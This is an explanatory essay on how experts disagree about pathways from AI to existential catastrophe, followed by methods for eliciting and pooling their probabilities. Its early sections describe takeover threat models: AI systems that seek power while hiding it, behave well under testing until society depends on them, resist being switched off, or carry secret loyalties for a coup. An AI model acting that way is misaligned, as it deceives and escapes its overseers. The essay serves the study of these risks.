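# Expert agreement and disagreement on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe

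## What is a threat model, and what would it mean to agree on one?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or some other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler alluded to machines dominating humanity. Alan Turing gave his own warning in 1950, as did Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, in 1960. The risk became a research subject mostly after 2000, through the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

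Many leading researchers now accept that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree a good deal about how. In *Open internship position + call for collaborations on threat model-dependent alignment* (2026), the Existential Risk Observatory says that researchers often talk past each other because they have different dangers in mind and do not spell them out. This is one observer's impression, from a notice recruiting for a project on the problem. Testing it means asking experts what they believe and comparing their answers, which requires being clear about what they would be agreeing on.

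### The terms

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counts as existential both the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Work on AI usually refers to humanity instead of intelligent life, as the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) does in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. If AI systems replaced humans and went on to build something splendid, that would be a catastrophe under the human-centred definition, but not necessarily under Bostrom's.

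Nobody has to die for the second kind of outcome to occur. In the earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom compared such losses to a life sentence in prison, which ends a person's prospects without killing them. Experts asked about "extinction" are therefore answering a different question from experts asked about "existential catastrophe", and the probability of existential catastrophe should be at least as high as that of extinction.

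A pathway is a chain of causes from the development or use of AI to an existential catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contains a flowchart of one in which AI becomes capable, firms adopt it widely, people lose economically viable jobs, and they cannot afford to survive. Laying out the steps shows where someone might object. For example, a reader can accept every step up to the lost jobs and still expect governments to support people who have no wages.

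A threat model is a researcher's account of one or more pathways, together with the assumptions that make them plausible. Rohin Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, splits it into a development model of how people come to build very powerful AI and a risk model of how that AI leads to catastrophe. He complained that researchers tended to have only one of the two. The classic picture of an AI that single-mindedly maximises some quantity lacked a development model, while predictions that powerful AI would come from language models lacked a risk model. A scenario is a short description of a pathway, written so that experts can judge how likely it is.

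### The main pathways

The best-known account comes from Yudkowsky and Bostrom. In it, an AI system becomes good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement, each gain makes the next one quicker, and the system soon outclasses humans at almost everything. Two theses explain why that would be dangerous. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different final goals would have reason to pursue similar intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips eliminates humans because they might switch it off and their bodies contain material it could use.

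In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) thought this was probably not how things would go, and gave a two-part account of what would happen instead. Part I is about measurement. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can easily measure, such as a fall in reported crimes, and much less good at pursuing what they actually care about, such as a fall in crime. As AI takes over more of society's decisions, the measures stop tracking what people care about, and the system becomes too complicated for people to correct. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper".

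Part II, the "bang", concerns AI systems that seek influence. Developers train systems by keeping whatever performs well. A system that seeks influence will also perform well, because that is how it gains influence, so good test results do not rule it out. Such systems stay useful and harmless until society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover from many failures at once. Then their incentives change and they stop cooperating. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he found it very plausible that it would do so by default.

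Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that could happen without any AI seizing power. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well because they depend on people. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI does the work instead, people lose their wages, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. Firms and states that keep humans in charge lose out to those that do not. People might stay rich for a long time while losing their say over where resources go, or they might be outbid for land and energy. Christiano attributed the catastrophes in both of his stories to a failure to make AI systems try to do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues think that succeeding at this for each system would not be enough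 to prevent catastrophe.

The remaining pathways depend on human decisions. In deliberate misuse, someone uses AI to cause mass destruction, for instance with an engineered pathogen. *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, by the research group AI Impacts, suggests this could become more common because terrorist groups are short of talented people, and AI would let them buy the thinking they cannot recruit. The group judged that this raises the danger, though "not massively". In AI-related war, the danger comes from rivalry between states. AI might intensify that rivalry, or produce weapons that trap well-meaning governments in a standoff, as nuclear weapons have done, even if it does exactly what its owners want.

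People could also use AI to seize power. Coups ordinarily need soldiers and officials to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that leaders could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to them, and that the heads of AI projects could build secret loyalties into the systems they supply. Whether such a coup is an existential catastrophe depends on how long the resulting regime lasts. Humanity can recover from a dictatorship that falls after forty years, disastrous as that is, but may not recover from one that uses AI to make itself permanent.

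### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh distinguishes threat models that depend on a single catastrophic event from those that don't. Under her decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

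Kasirzadeh lists three differences between sudden and gradual catastrophe: where the trouble starts (one superintelligence, or many ordinary AI systems), how it spreads (everywhere at once, or through particular clusters of institutions), and how it develops (steady acceleration in one direction, or separate disruptions that worsen each other). Her illustration of the gradual kind, set in 2040, combines problems that would not be existential alone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have wrecked public discussion, and household devices are full of security holes. An AI-driven cyberattack then takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, years of disinformation hinder any joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

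Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. This seems to answer half of the objection, because interconnection explains why a collapse would reach everyone but not why it would be permanent, as an existential catastrophe must be.

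Kasirzadeh's story and that of Kulveit and colleagues also differ, though both are called "gradual". Kasirzadeh's ends with a trigger and a visible breakdown, while the other needs no trigger, and the economy may boom throughout. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both, treats them as one family that assumes AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption fits the story of Kulveit and colleagues better, because uninterrupted progress is more plausible in a booming economy than in a collapsing one.

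Christiano's Part II is also hard to classify. Its sudden ending seems decisive, but its many AI systems, long build-up of dependence and outside trigger all seem accumulative. In his view, it differs from an ordinary collapse because powerful influence-seeking systems are still there afterwards. Two researchers could believe this same story and classify it differently.

### Five things to agree on

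"Agreement about AI risk" can mean agreement on any of these:

1. which pathways are possible
2. how each pathway works
3. how likely each is relative to the others
4. how large the total risk is
5. what to do about it

Agreement on what is possible is the easiest to reach, since someone can grant that all the pathways are possible and still give each of them odds of one in a million. Even this agreement isn't automatic, because people using a model don't get the chance to disagree about pathways it leaves out. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh draws on Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that a model of AI risk by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne omits some of the ways a catastrophe could happen.

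Researchers can largely agree on how a pathway works while other questions remain open. In *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), members of Google DeepMind's safety team set out a threat model that they could all more or less accept. In this model, developers scale up systems of roughly the current kind. Flawed feedback in training, and goals that carry over badly to new situations, produce an AI that plans towards ends nobody intended. The AI seeks power and hides that it is doing so, and society responds poorly to the warning signs. The team concluded that alignment researchers probably agree more about where the risk comes from than it appears from their arguments. They still disagreed about how hard the problem is and what would count as solving it. The team members were colleagues discussing only misaligned AI, so this is evidence of agreement within one family of pathways, not about how that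 family compares with war or a coup.

Agreement on the pathways is only loosely connected to agreement on what to do. Kasirzadeh thinks that decisive risks call for central control, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that accumulative risks call for many bodies watching different sectors, as financial regulators watch for systemic trouble. Someone who thinks one type is far likelier than the other would presumably fund work on it first, but likelihood isn't the only consideration. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) lists four areas of severe risk, which are misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and then concentrates on technical approaches to the first two. A company could make that choice because its engineers can work on those problems, whatever it believes about the other two.

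### Total risk and conditional risk

Relative likelihood and total risk are the two that surveys put numbers on, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. The total risk is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe at all. The conditional probability of a pathway is its probability *given* that such a catastrophe happens, which is to say its share of the blame. Multiplying them gives the probability that a catastrophe happens by that pathway:

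P(catastrophe by this pathway) = P(catastrophe) × P(this pathway | catastrophe)

This example uses four imaginary experts and, to keep the arithmetic simple, two pathways that never occur together. The pathways are misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with unintended goals take control from humans, and gradual disempowerment.

| Expert | Total risk | Takeover's share | Disempowerment's share | Probability of takeover | Probability of disempowerment |
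|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| C | 20% | 60% | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| D | 0.2% | 60% | 40% | 0.12% | 0.08% |

Suppose a survey asks only for the total risk. A and B both answer 10%, so they appear to agree perfectly, even though they expect different catastrophes. C and D answer 20% and 0.2%, so the survey does detect their hundredfold disagreement. A survey that asks only for shares would show a large disagreement between A and B and none between C and D.

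Both disagreements matter in practice. If A and B had the same safety budget, they might spend it on different things. C and D could well spend a given budget the same way, but they would argue about whether it should be a hundred times larger.

The DeepMind team used the conditional form. They asked which threat model would most likely be behind a catastrophe from misaligned AI if one occurred, setting aside how likely that was. A 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers also asked for conditional probabilities. This lets optimists and pessimists compare answers, but Expert D has to imagine a world that D is almost sure will never exist. D's answer may mostly reflect which of D's reasons for optimism D trusts least.

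A pathway's share can also change when its estimated probability hasn't. An expert who puts takeover at 5% and has never considered any other pathway gives takeover a 100% share. If the expert then reads Kulveit and colleagues and adds another 5% for gradual disempowerment, takeover's share drops to half, though the expert thinks it exactly as likely as before. It therefore helps to have the total probability and the shares from the same people, because multiplying them gives the probability of each pathway.

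### Pathways that overlap

The sources mostly describe catastrophes in which pathways combine, although the table assumed that a catastrophe happens by one or the other. Christiano expected his two problems to interact, with the world of Part I turning into that of Part II. He thought the final breakdown would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Kasirzadeh's 2040 story includes misuse, economic collapse and war. A coup could also lead to an AI takeover, because a ruler who replaces the army with AI has removed the soldiers who might have stopped the AI.

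When pathways overlap, their conditional probabilities can add up to more than 100% without contradiction. Suppose an expert thinks that 70% of AI catastrophes would involve gradual disempowerment, 60% would involve a takeover, and all would involve at least one of the two. These figures sum to 130% because 30% of the catastrophes would involve both.

Surveys often require the shares assigned to different threat models to sum to 100%, so each expert has to decide how to classify scenarios that fit more than one. Three experts might all expect the same sequence, in which people slowly lose influence, a war breaks out, and AI systems take control during the fighting. One classifies it as gradual disempowerment because that came first, another as war because people might have had time to recover without it, and the third as takeover because that is how it ended. The survey would then show a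 three-way split among experts who expect the same future.

A survey could reduce the problem by asking respondents to choose the step after which recovery became impossible. This works fairly well for a war or a sudden seizure of control, but badly for Christiano's Part I, where there may never be a moment when people agree that things have gone wrong.

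## How are experts' judgements about AI risk gathered?

No existential catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate the risk of one by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Nor can anyone check a forecast in time for the result to be useful. Even if humanity reaches 2100 unharmed, that outcome will be consistent with a risk of either 1% or 30%.

Researchers use expert elicitation, a planned procedure for obtaining judgements, often probabilities, from people with relevant knowledge. These probabilities are degrees of belief, so an expert who puts the risk at 10% is reporting how strongly they expect a catastrophe, not how often catastrophes happen.

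*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 66 sources on the probability of existential hazards, from asteroids to pandemics. Of these, 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to a specific model, data or analytical argument. Formal models still require judgement. Two analyses in the review used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from influenza research, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

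Beard and colleagues rated the available methods on four criteria: rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and utility for purposes such as setting policy. These are their ratings for the methods that depend on opinion:

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low/Medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
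| Survey that gives some experts' answers more weight | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as a Delphi study | High/Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction market | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The ratings are informal, and Beard and colleagues were unsure of several of them. Still, the ratings help explain why surveys are so common in work on AI risk. The structured methods are better on most criteria, but they take more time and skill to run.

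### Surveys and interviews

A one-off survey is the simplest way to ask experts which pathway to an AI catastrophe is most likely. Each expert receives the same list of pathways, such as misaligned takeover, gradual disempowerment, misuse, war and coups, and divides 100% among them without seeing anyone else's answers. The researcher can then see how much the experts' figures for each pathway vary.

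When experts divide the risk among scenarios, researchers can't see from the shares why the experts' answers differ. One expert may give war a high share because they expect AI to start wars, and another because they expect a war to destroy a society that AI has already weakened.

Surveys can collect many answers, and averaging them helps when people's errors are independent, because guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low. However, Beard and colleagues point out that experts often complete these surveys at conferences, where they may influence each other, and that even remote, anonymous answers may not be independent in such a close-knit field. If most respondents got their picture of AI risk from the same few writers, adding respondents will mostly repeat those writers' mistakes.

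A structured interview lets a researcher ask what an answer means. Beard and colleagues describe unpublished interviews in which David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. The experts tended to reject the idea. Manheim explained that other natural events could have catastrophic effects, and challenged them to give a fundamental reason why a disease could not. He then had them think about what properties such a disease would need. After this, he got useful answers with reasonable consensus. One expert still said such a disease was impossible, but now gave the reason that public health measures would always be enough to prevent it.

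A questionnaire would have recorded only a zero from that expert. The reason behind the zero is more useful because other people can argue with it. An interviewer could likewise ask an AI researcher who answers "war" to describe the war, what AI contributed to it and why humanity never recovered. The interviewer gets both a probability and an explanation, and the expert doesn't see colleagues' views. This makes it possible to tell whether experts disagree about the world or are using words differently.

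The interviewer's prompts are themselves arguments, so they can bias the answers. Manheim had good reason to press experts who called the disease impossible, but an interviewer who presses only the sceptics will probably get higher estimates. The interviews are also hard for others to check. Manheim's experts did not want him to quote them, because they thought even discussing such extreme events could damage their reputations.

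### The Delphi method

In a Delphi study, experts respond to each other's views without meeting. The RAND Corporation developed the method in the 1950s, and according to Daye (2018), its creators repeatedly changed both the procedure and the premises behind it. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, give four features that define it: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback, and a statistical average as the group's answer. A classic Delphi study on AI pathways would go like this:

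1. Each expert privately lists the ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe.
2. A facilitator merges these into one list.
3. Each expert estimates how likely every pathway on the list is.
4. The facilitator sends everyone the median for each pathway, along with the upper and lower quartiles, which mark the limits of the middle half of the answers. Experts whose answers fall outside those limits may have to explain themselves, still anonymously.
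5. The experts read this and revise their answers if they want to. The facilitator repeats the feedback until the answers stop changing much.

Participants answer anonymously so that they don't defer to a famous colleague and can change their minds without losing face. The facilitator ends up with estimates from each round and written reasons. Comparing the rounds shows which disagreements remain after people have seen each other's answers.

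Rowe and Wright recommend panels of five to twenty people with varied knowledge, and usually about three rounds. They also tentatively suggest collecting reasons from everyone, instead of only from outliers as the classic rule requires, because people who make similar forecasts may have different reasons for them. This matters for threat models. Under the classic rule, two experts who both give takeover a 50% chance might never have to explain why, even if one imagines a single superintelligence and the other a slow accumulation of influence-seeking systems.

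Most Delphi studies skip the open first round, and the organisers write the list themselves. This is easier for everyone, but the experts lose their best opportunity to say that the list is wrong.

Beard and colleagues knew of no Delphi study that had produced probabilities for an existential risk. They thought AI was a prime candidate for structured methods because so many existing estimates came from unstructured surveys. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) has since used the Delphi method with 272 experts, although mostly on catastrophes much less severe than existential ones.

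### Adding discussion

Some protocols let experts talk to each other, because written feedback is a slow way to clear up misunderstandings. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts look into the question and make private first estimates. They then see the group's answers, discuss the differences, and make second estimates anonymously, which the facilitator combines. In *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues present the protocol for use in conservation, where they say most elicitation is still informal.

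IDEA does not push the group towards consensus. On the pathway question, two experts might discover that one counts a general who seizes power with an AI army as misuse, while the other counts it as takeover because AI does the fighting. They can agree on a definition and estimate again. Any remaining difference is more likely to be a real disagreement.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also begins with individual judgements, but the group then has to agree on a single probability distribution. *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan, 2023) describes this distribution as what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing all the experts, whose own beliefs may still differ. For example, an expert who is convinced that takeover is by far the most likely pathway could accept that such an observer would give it a probability of only 40%.

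This is useful to a government that needs one distribution to plan with. For someone studying how far experts agree, the private estimates from the start of the session are more informative than the final result, because a group can agree about the observer while its members still disagree with each other.

Discussion also brings back some of the problems that anonymity was meant to solve. The OTexts forecasting textbook warns in *The Delphi method* that the loudest person may have too much influence. The evidence on whether talking helps is mixed. Rowe and Wright compared Delphi with the nominal group technique, in which people talk between private estimates. Some studies found that the groups that talked were more accurate, one favoured Delphi, and several found no notable difference.

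### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions, and the organisers score their answers once the outcomes are known. The best-known example is the Good Judgment Project, in which more than 2,000 people estimated the likelihood of world events. Some consistently did well, whatever the subject, and the project called them superforecasters. Participants also worked in teams so they could share information and would have to justify their probabilities to each other.

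The project used the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and one who gave it a 30% chance scores 0.49, which is worse. Averaging the scores over many questions shows whose probabilities tend to be close to the truth.

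Forecasts about which pathway is most likely can't be scored in this way. Organisers can still ask about extinction, as they did in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but they have to judge the forecasters by their records on other questions. According to Beard and colleagues, superforecasters were significantly less successful when forecasting more than twelve months ahead. It isn't clear how much skill at forecasting next year's elections carries over to judging the next century.

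Prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, have a more awkward version of this problem. Beard and colleagues describe a question about human extinction on the forecasting site Metaculus, which asked users to trade "in good faith" because it could never pay out if humanity went extinct.

Unlike an ordinary survey, a forecasting tournament that includes short-range questions about AI can show whether people who expect a takeover also disagree with others about what will happen in the next two years. If they do, events will settle part of the disagreement. If both groups make the same short-range forecasts, they must disagree about what comes later, and waiting two years won't do much to resolve it.

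### Working with an opponent, and asking what is missing

An adversarial collaboration is a joint inquiry by people who disagree. An organiser could pair someone who thinks AI takeover is the most likely path to existential catastrophe with someone who thinks gradual disempowerment is. They would hear each other's arguments in full and look for a crux, a claim that would change one person's conclusion if that person changed their mind about it. For example, they might both expect AI to replace most human workers, but only one might expect training to produce systems that seek power. They could then work out which experiments or events would count as evidence for or against that claim.

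Such a project mainly produces a description of the disagreement between two experts, possibly with new probabilities. It can succeed even if neither expert changes their mind, provided that both accept the description. It can show in detail why the two differ, but it involves too few people to show how many other experts share either view.

Most of the methods described so far require someone to decide which pathways to ask about. In an open consultation, researchers circulate a draft list, either of pathways or of documents that describe them, and ask experts what is missing. An expert might reply that the list omits the pathway they think is most likely. Respondents sometimes see each other's suggestions. The consultation produces a longer or better-organised list, but no probabilities.

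Asking experts to suggest additions to a list of pathways to existential catastrophe can uncover disagreement about which pathways are possible. But when an expert suggests nothing, it is hard to tell whether they think the list is complete or haven't read it. A suggestion also doesn't show that other experts take the new pathway seriously, so researchers would need another method to find that out.

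### Choices that shape the answer

Whatever the method, the organisers have to decide who counts as an expert. AI safety researchers have spent the most time thinking about the pathways to existential catastrophe, but many of them chose the field because they were already worried. Other AI researchers are less likely to have chosen their field for that reason, but may never have thought about the question before being asked. Specialists in war, epidemics or economics know about the later steps of some pathways, but perhaps little about AI.

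Knowing the subject does seem to matter. Rowe and Wright cite an experiment in which staff of a computing corporation and naval personnel estimated facts over several Delphi rounds. Over the rounds, accuracy rose on questions in the panel's own field and fell on other questions. But nobody has a test for expertise in existential catastrophe. Rowe and Wright advise choosing experts whose combined knowledge covers the whole problem, which seems sensible here because a pathway to catastrophe may run from machine learning through politics to famine.

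The list of scenarios also affects experts' estimates. If a pathway is left out, respondents give its share to the others. Splitting a pathway into parts tends to raise its total, because the details remind people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook. An expert who gives "AI-related war" 15% might give 10% each to nuclear war, war with autonomous weapons and war over control of AI chips, without learning anything new. An "other" option helps a little, but respondents have to think of what belongs in it.

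Organisers also have to define the outcome, and small changes in wording can have large effects. Rowe and Wright cite a 1940 survey in which 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% believed in it "to the extent of allowing radicals to hold meetings" and express their views to the community. Questions about AI catastrophe can have the same problem. For Saeri and colleagues, a catastrophic outcome could be more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different ways for the same risk to reach that threshold. Their figures can't be used as estimates of existential risk, because an existential catastrophe would be far worse than the threshold requires.

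The time horizon a survey asks about can change which pathway experts rank highest. Saeri and colleagues asked about the next five years. That is long enough for someone to misuse AI to make a weapon, but probably too short for people to gradually lose control of their economies and governments. An expert could choose misuse for the next five years and gradual disempowerment for the next hundred without contradiction. If one survey asks about 2030 and another about 2100, different results may not mean the experts disagree.

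### Do Delphi panels learn or conform?

Experts' answers in a Delphi study generally move closer together from round to round. The final answers are more trustworthy than the first ones if this happens because the experts learn from each other, but their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right if they are just going along with the group.

Experts' answers can converge without anyone learning anything. Suppose five experts give takeover shares of 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 80%. They see that the median is 50%, and each moves halfway towards it, to 35%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 65%. The interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the answers, has halved from 40 percentage points to 20, but the median is still 50% and nobody has heard an argument. The group's estimate improves only if experts further from the truth move more than those closer to it.

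There is some evidence that Delphi panels improve the accuracy of group judgements. Rowe and Wright compared them with simple averages of people's independent answers. Twelve studies favoured Delphi, two favoured the averages and two found no substantial difference. But only five of the twelve found a clear, significant improvement, and two of those may have analysed the same data. Delphi panels also did better than ordinary group meetings in five studies, worse in one and about the same in two. Much of this research used students as panellists and asked them things like the diameter of Jupiter. Researchers could measure accuracy because the answers were already known, which is not the case for AI catastrophe.

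An experiment by Rowe and Wright suggests that what people see between rounds affects how much their accuracy improves. Some participants received no feedback, some received averages, and some received other people's reasons without the averages. Accuracy improved most among those who saw reasons. They changed their forecasts less than the others did, but when they changed them, they tended to move towards the truth. A large shift in opinion is therefore not in itself a good sign of learning. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi* (2020) found that having time to reflect was an important reason people changed their answers, so some of the movement may not come from the group.

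Critics have long suspected that the Delphi method produces artificial agreement. *Delphi Critique* calls the result "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue more mildly that anonymity does not remove all social pressure. For instance, panellists may treat a colleague's confidence as a sign of status when it is weak evidence of expertise. Bloor (2013) mentions the possibility that people conform because they are bored. Panellists also tend to drop out between rounds, and if those with unusual views leave first, the answers will converge without anyone changing their mind.

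Barrios Cerrejón, Guilera Ferré and colleagues (2021) provide the most direct evidence of a majority's influence. In five Delphi studies, 628 mental health experts judged whether various categories were relevant to a topic, and then saw what percentage of the panel had said yes. Opinion shifted further towards the group when at least 75% had agreed that a category was relevant, but tended to shift away from the group when fewer had agreed. If AI researchers behave similarly, feedback might make support for a pathway nearly unanimous if it starts at 80%, but reduce it if it starts at 65%.

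Experts who change their judgements to match the majority may be doing so rationally. If most of your competent colleagues disagree with you, that is some evidence that you are wrong, even when you haven't heard their reasons. The evidence is weaker if they all learned the subject from the same sources. An organiser can't tell from the number of experts who change their judgements whether they are responding to this evidence or conforming irrationally.

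In other studies, people changed their minds much less often. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, gave 252 online participants ten yes-or-no forecasting questions and always showed them a two-to-one majority against their answer. At most, participants changed just over one answer in ten. About as many changes were for the worse as for the better, so accuracy didn't improve overall. The design may partly explain this, because even participants who were right saw a majority against them. The participants also weren't a panel of experts, but the result still counts against the idea that people simply follow the majority.

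Who the panellists are may matter more. *Policy experts' propensity to change their opinion along Delphi rounds* (Makkonen, Hujala and Uusivuori, 2016) studied a real panel on farming and forestry policy that received both figures and arguments. The majority's position prompted people to change their minds, but on farming policy, representatives of interest groups held on to their opinions more than other panellists did. Something similar could happen on an AI panel if some members have built their careers on one threat model. The uncommitted members would then change their minds the most, and the final answer would shift towards the most stubborn camp's view.

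An organiser can guard against some of this by asking everyone for reasons in every round and checking whether the reasons change along with the forecasts. Rowe and Wright also advise against adding rounds to force a consensus when panellists' forecasts differ for fundamental reasons. A panel that settles into two stable camps is still informative, especially if the written reasons show why the camps disagree.

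## How are judgements combined, and how is disagreement measured?

Organisers usually want one figure that summarises the experts' probabilities, and they produce it with an aggregation rule. When estimates differ as widely as they often do for AI risk, the choice of rule can change this figure severalfold.

### The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds

Suppose five experts put the total risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The mean is the sum of the estimates divided by the number of experts:

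mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n = (0.1 + 1 + 5 + 20 + 50) / 5 = 15.2%

The median is the middle estimate once they are in order, which here is 5%. (With an even number of experts, it is halfway between the middle two.)

The geometric mean of odds takes more work. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. You multiply the experts' odds together, take the nth root, and turn the result back into a probability:

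pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p / (1 − p)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

The five experts' odds are roughly 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1. The fifth root of their product is about 0.042, or a probability of about 4.0%.

The rules also respond differently when one expert gives a more extreme answer:

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
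|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 15.2% | 5% | 4.0% |
| Lowest falls from 0.1% to one in a million | 15.2% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Highest rises from 50% to 90% | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |

Taking the mean of the experts' probabilities makes sense if one expert is roughly right and you have no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on forecasting, defends the mean on this ground. If one of five experts says 50% and has a one-in-five chance of being right, that alone adds 10 percentage points to the combined estimate of the risk, however confident the other four are that nothing will happen.

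The median is the middle estimate in a ranked list. This protects the result from a careless or mischievous answer, but it also means that the most worried expert could move from 50% to 99% without changing a median of 5%.

The geometric mean of odds works well when experts have good reasons for their extreme answers. Someone who says "one in a million" is claiming to know far more than someone who says "one in a thousand", and this method gives that difference a lot of weight, which can distort the result if the claim is unfounded. A single answer of 0% makes the pooled probability zero, whatever the other experts answer.

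Under this rule, a discovery that doubles every expert's odds also doubles the pooled odds, so it doesn't matter whether the experts hear about it before or after the organiser pools their answers. The order does matter with the mean. If the five experts update first, their new mean is 22.3%, but doubling the odds of the old mean gives 26.4%.

The mean tends to do worst on questions with known outcomes. People who replied to the essay point out that the median and the geometric mean of odds consistently beat the mean on single yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. But forecasters can learn from past results on most of these questions, which may make their extreme answers more trustworthy than extreme answers about AI catastrophe.

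### Combining shares and steps

When experts divide 100% among pathways, the mean has the advantage that the combined figures also add up to 100%. In an example adapted from the essay, one expert gives takeover 50% and gives disempowerment and war 25% each. A second expert gives disempowerment 50% and the other two 25% each, and a third does the same for war. The means are 33.3% for each pathway, which add up to 100%. The medians are 25% each and add up to 75%, while the geometric means of odds are about 32.5% each and add up to about 97%. An organiser can rescale the medians or geometric means to reach 100%, but the figure for takeover then depends on whether the survey treated disempowerment and war as separate pathways or as one.

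All three rules can go wrong when organisers combine the steps of an argument separately. Beard and colleagues note that multiplying a group's median probability of superintelligence by its median probability of extinction given superintelligence can produce a figure quite different from the group's median for extinction by superintelligence. Here is an extreme case with two experts:

| | Superintelligence arrives | Extinction, if it arrives | Extinction by superintelligence |
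|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Expert B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Combined step by step | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Suppose one expert gives the two steps probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 10% and 90%. Both experts' figures imply a risk of 9%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 50% for each step, so combining the experts' figures step by step gives a risk of 25%. It is safer to multiply each expert's own figures first and then combine the products. Granger Morgan says in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that one should definitely not combine experts' distributions if they will be inputs to a non-linear model, and a model that multiplies probabilities is non-linear.

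### Extremising

Forecasters sometimes extremise a pooled figure, which means moving it towards 0% or 100%. A common method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, the five experts' pooled odds of 0.042 become about 0.0087, so the pooled probability falls from 4.0% to 0.9%. A pooled probability above 50% would rise instead.

A combined probability can reasonably be more extreme than the experts' average because each expert may have only part of the evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who start at 50%, find independent evidence against a claim, and each move to 25%. Each expert's evidence favours the claim being false by 3 to 1. Together, the evidence favours it being false by 9 to 1, so someone who had all the evidence would say 10%. Any ordinary average of the two experts' probabilities would still be 25%.

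The direction of the adjustment depends on where the experts started. If both had begun at 10% and risen to 25%, their combined evidence would justify 50%, and moving the pooled figure towards zero would make it worse. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla (2021) tentatively recommends extremising and, more hesitantly, offers a version that starts from the rate at which past questions turned out "yes". Extremising is hard to justify here because there is no such rate for existential catastrophes, and because experts on AI risk have read many of the same arguments, so treating their evidence as independent would count those arguments several times.

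### Cooke's classical model

The methods described so far weight every expert equally. The classical model, developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who do better on calibration questions. These are mixed in with the questions of interest, and the person running the study already knows their answers or will soon learn them.

Experts usually answer each question with a low, a middle and a high value, which they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of exceeding the true answer. If an expert is well calibrated, the true answers to 20 calibration questions should include about one below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

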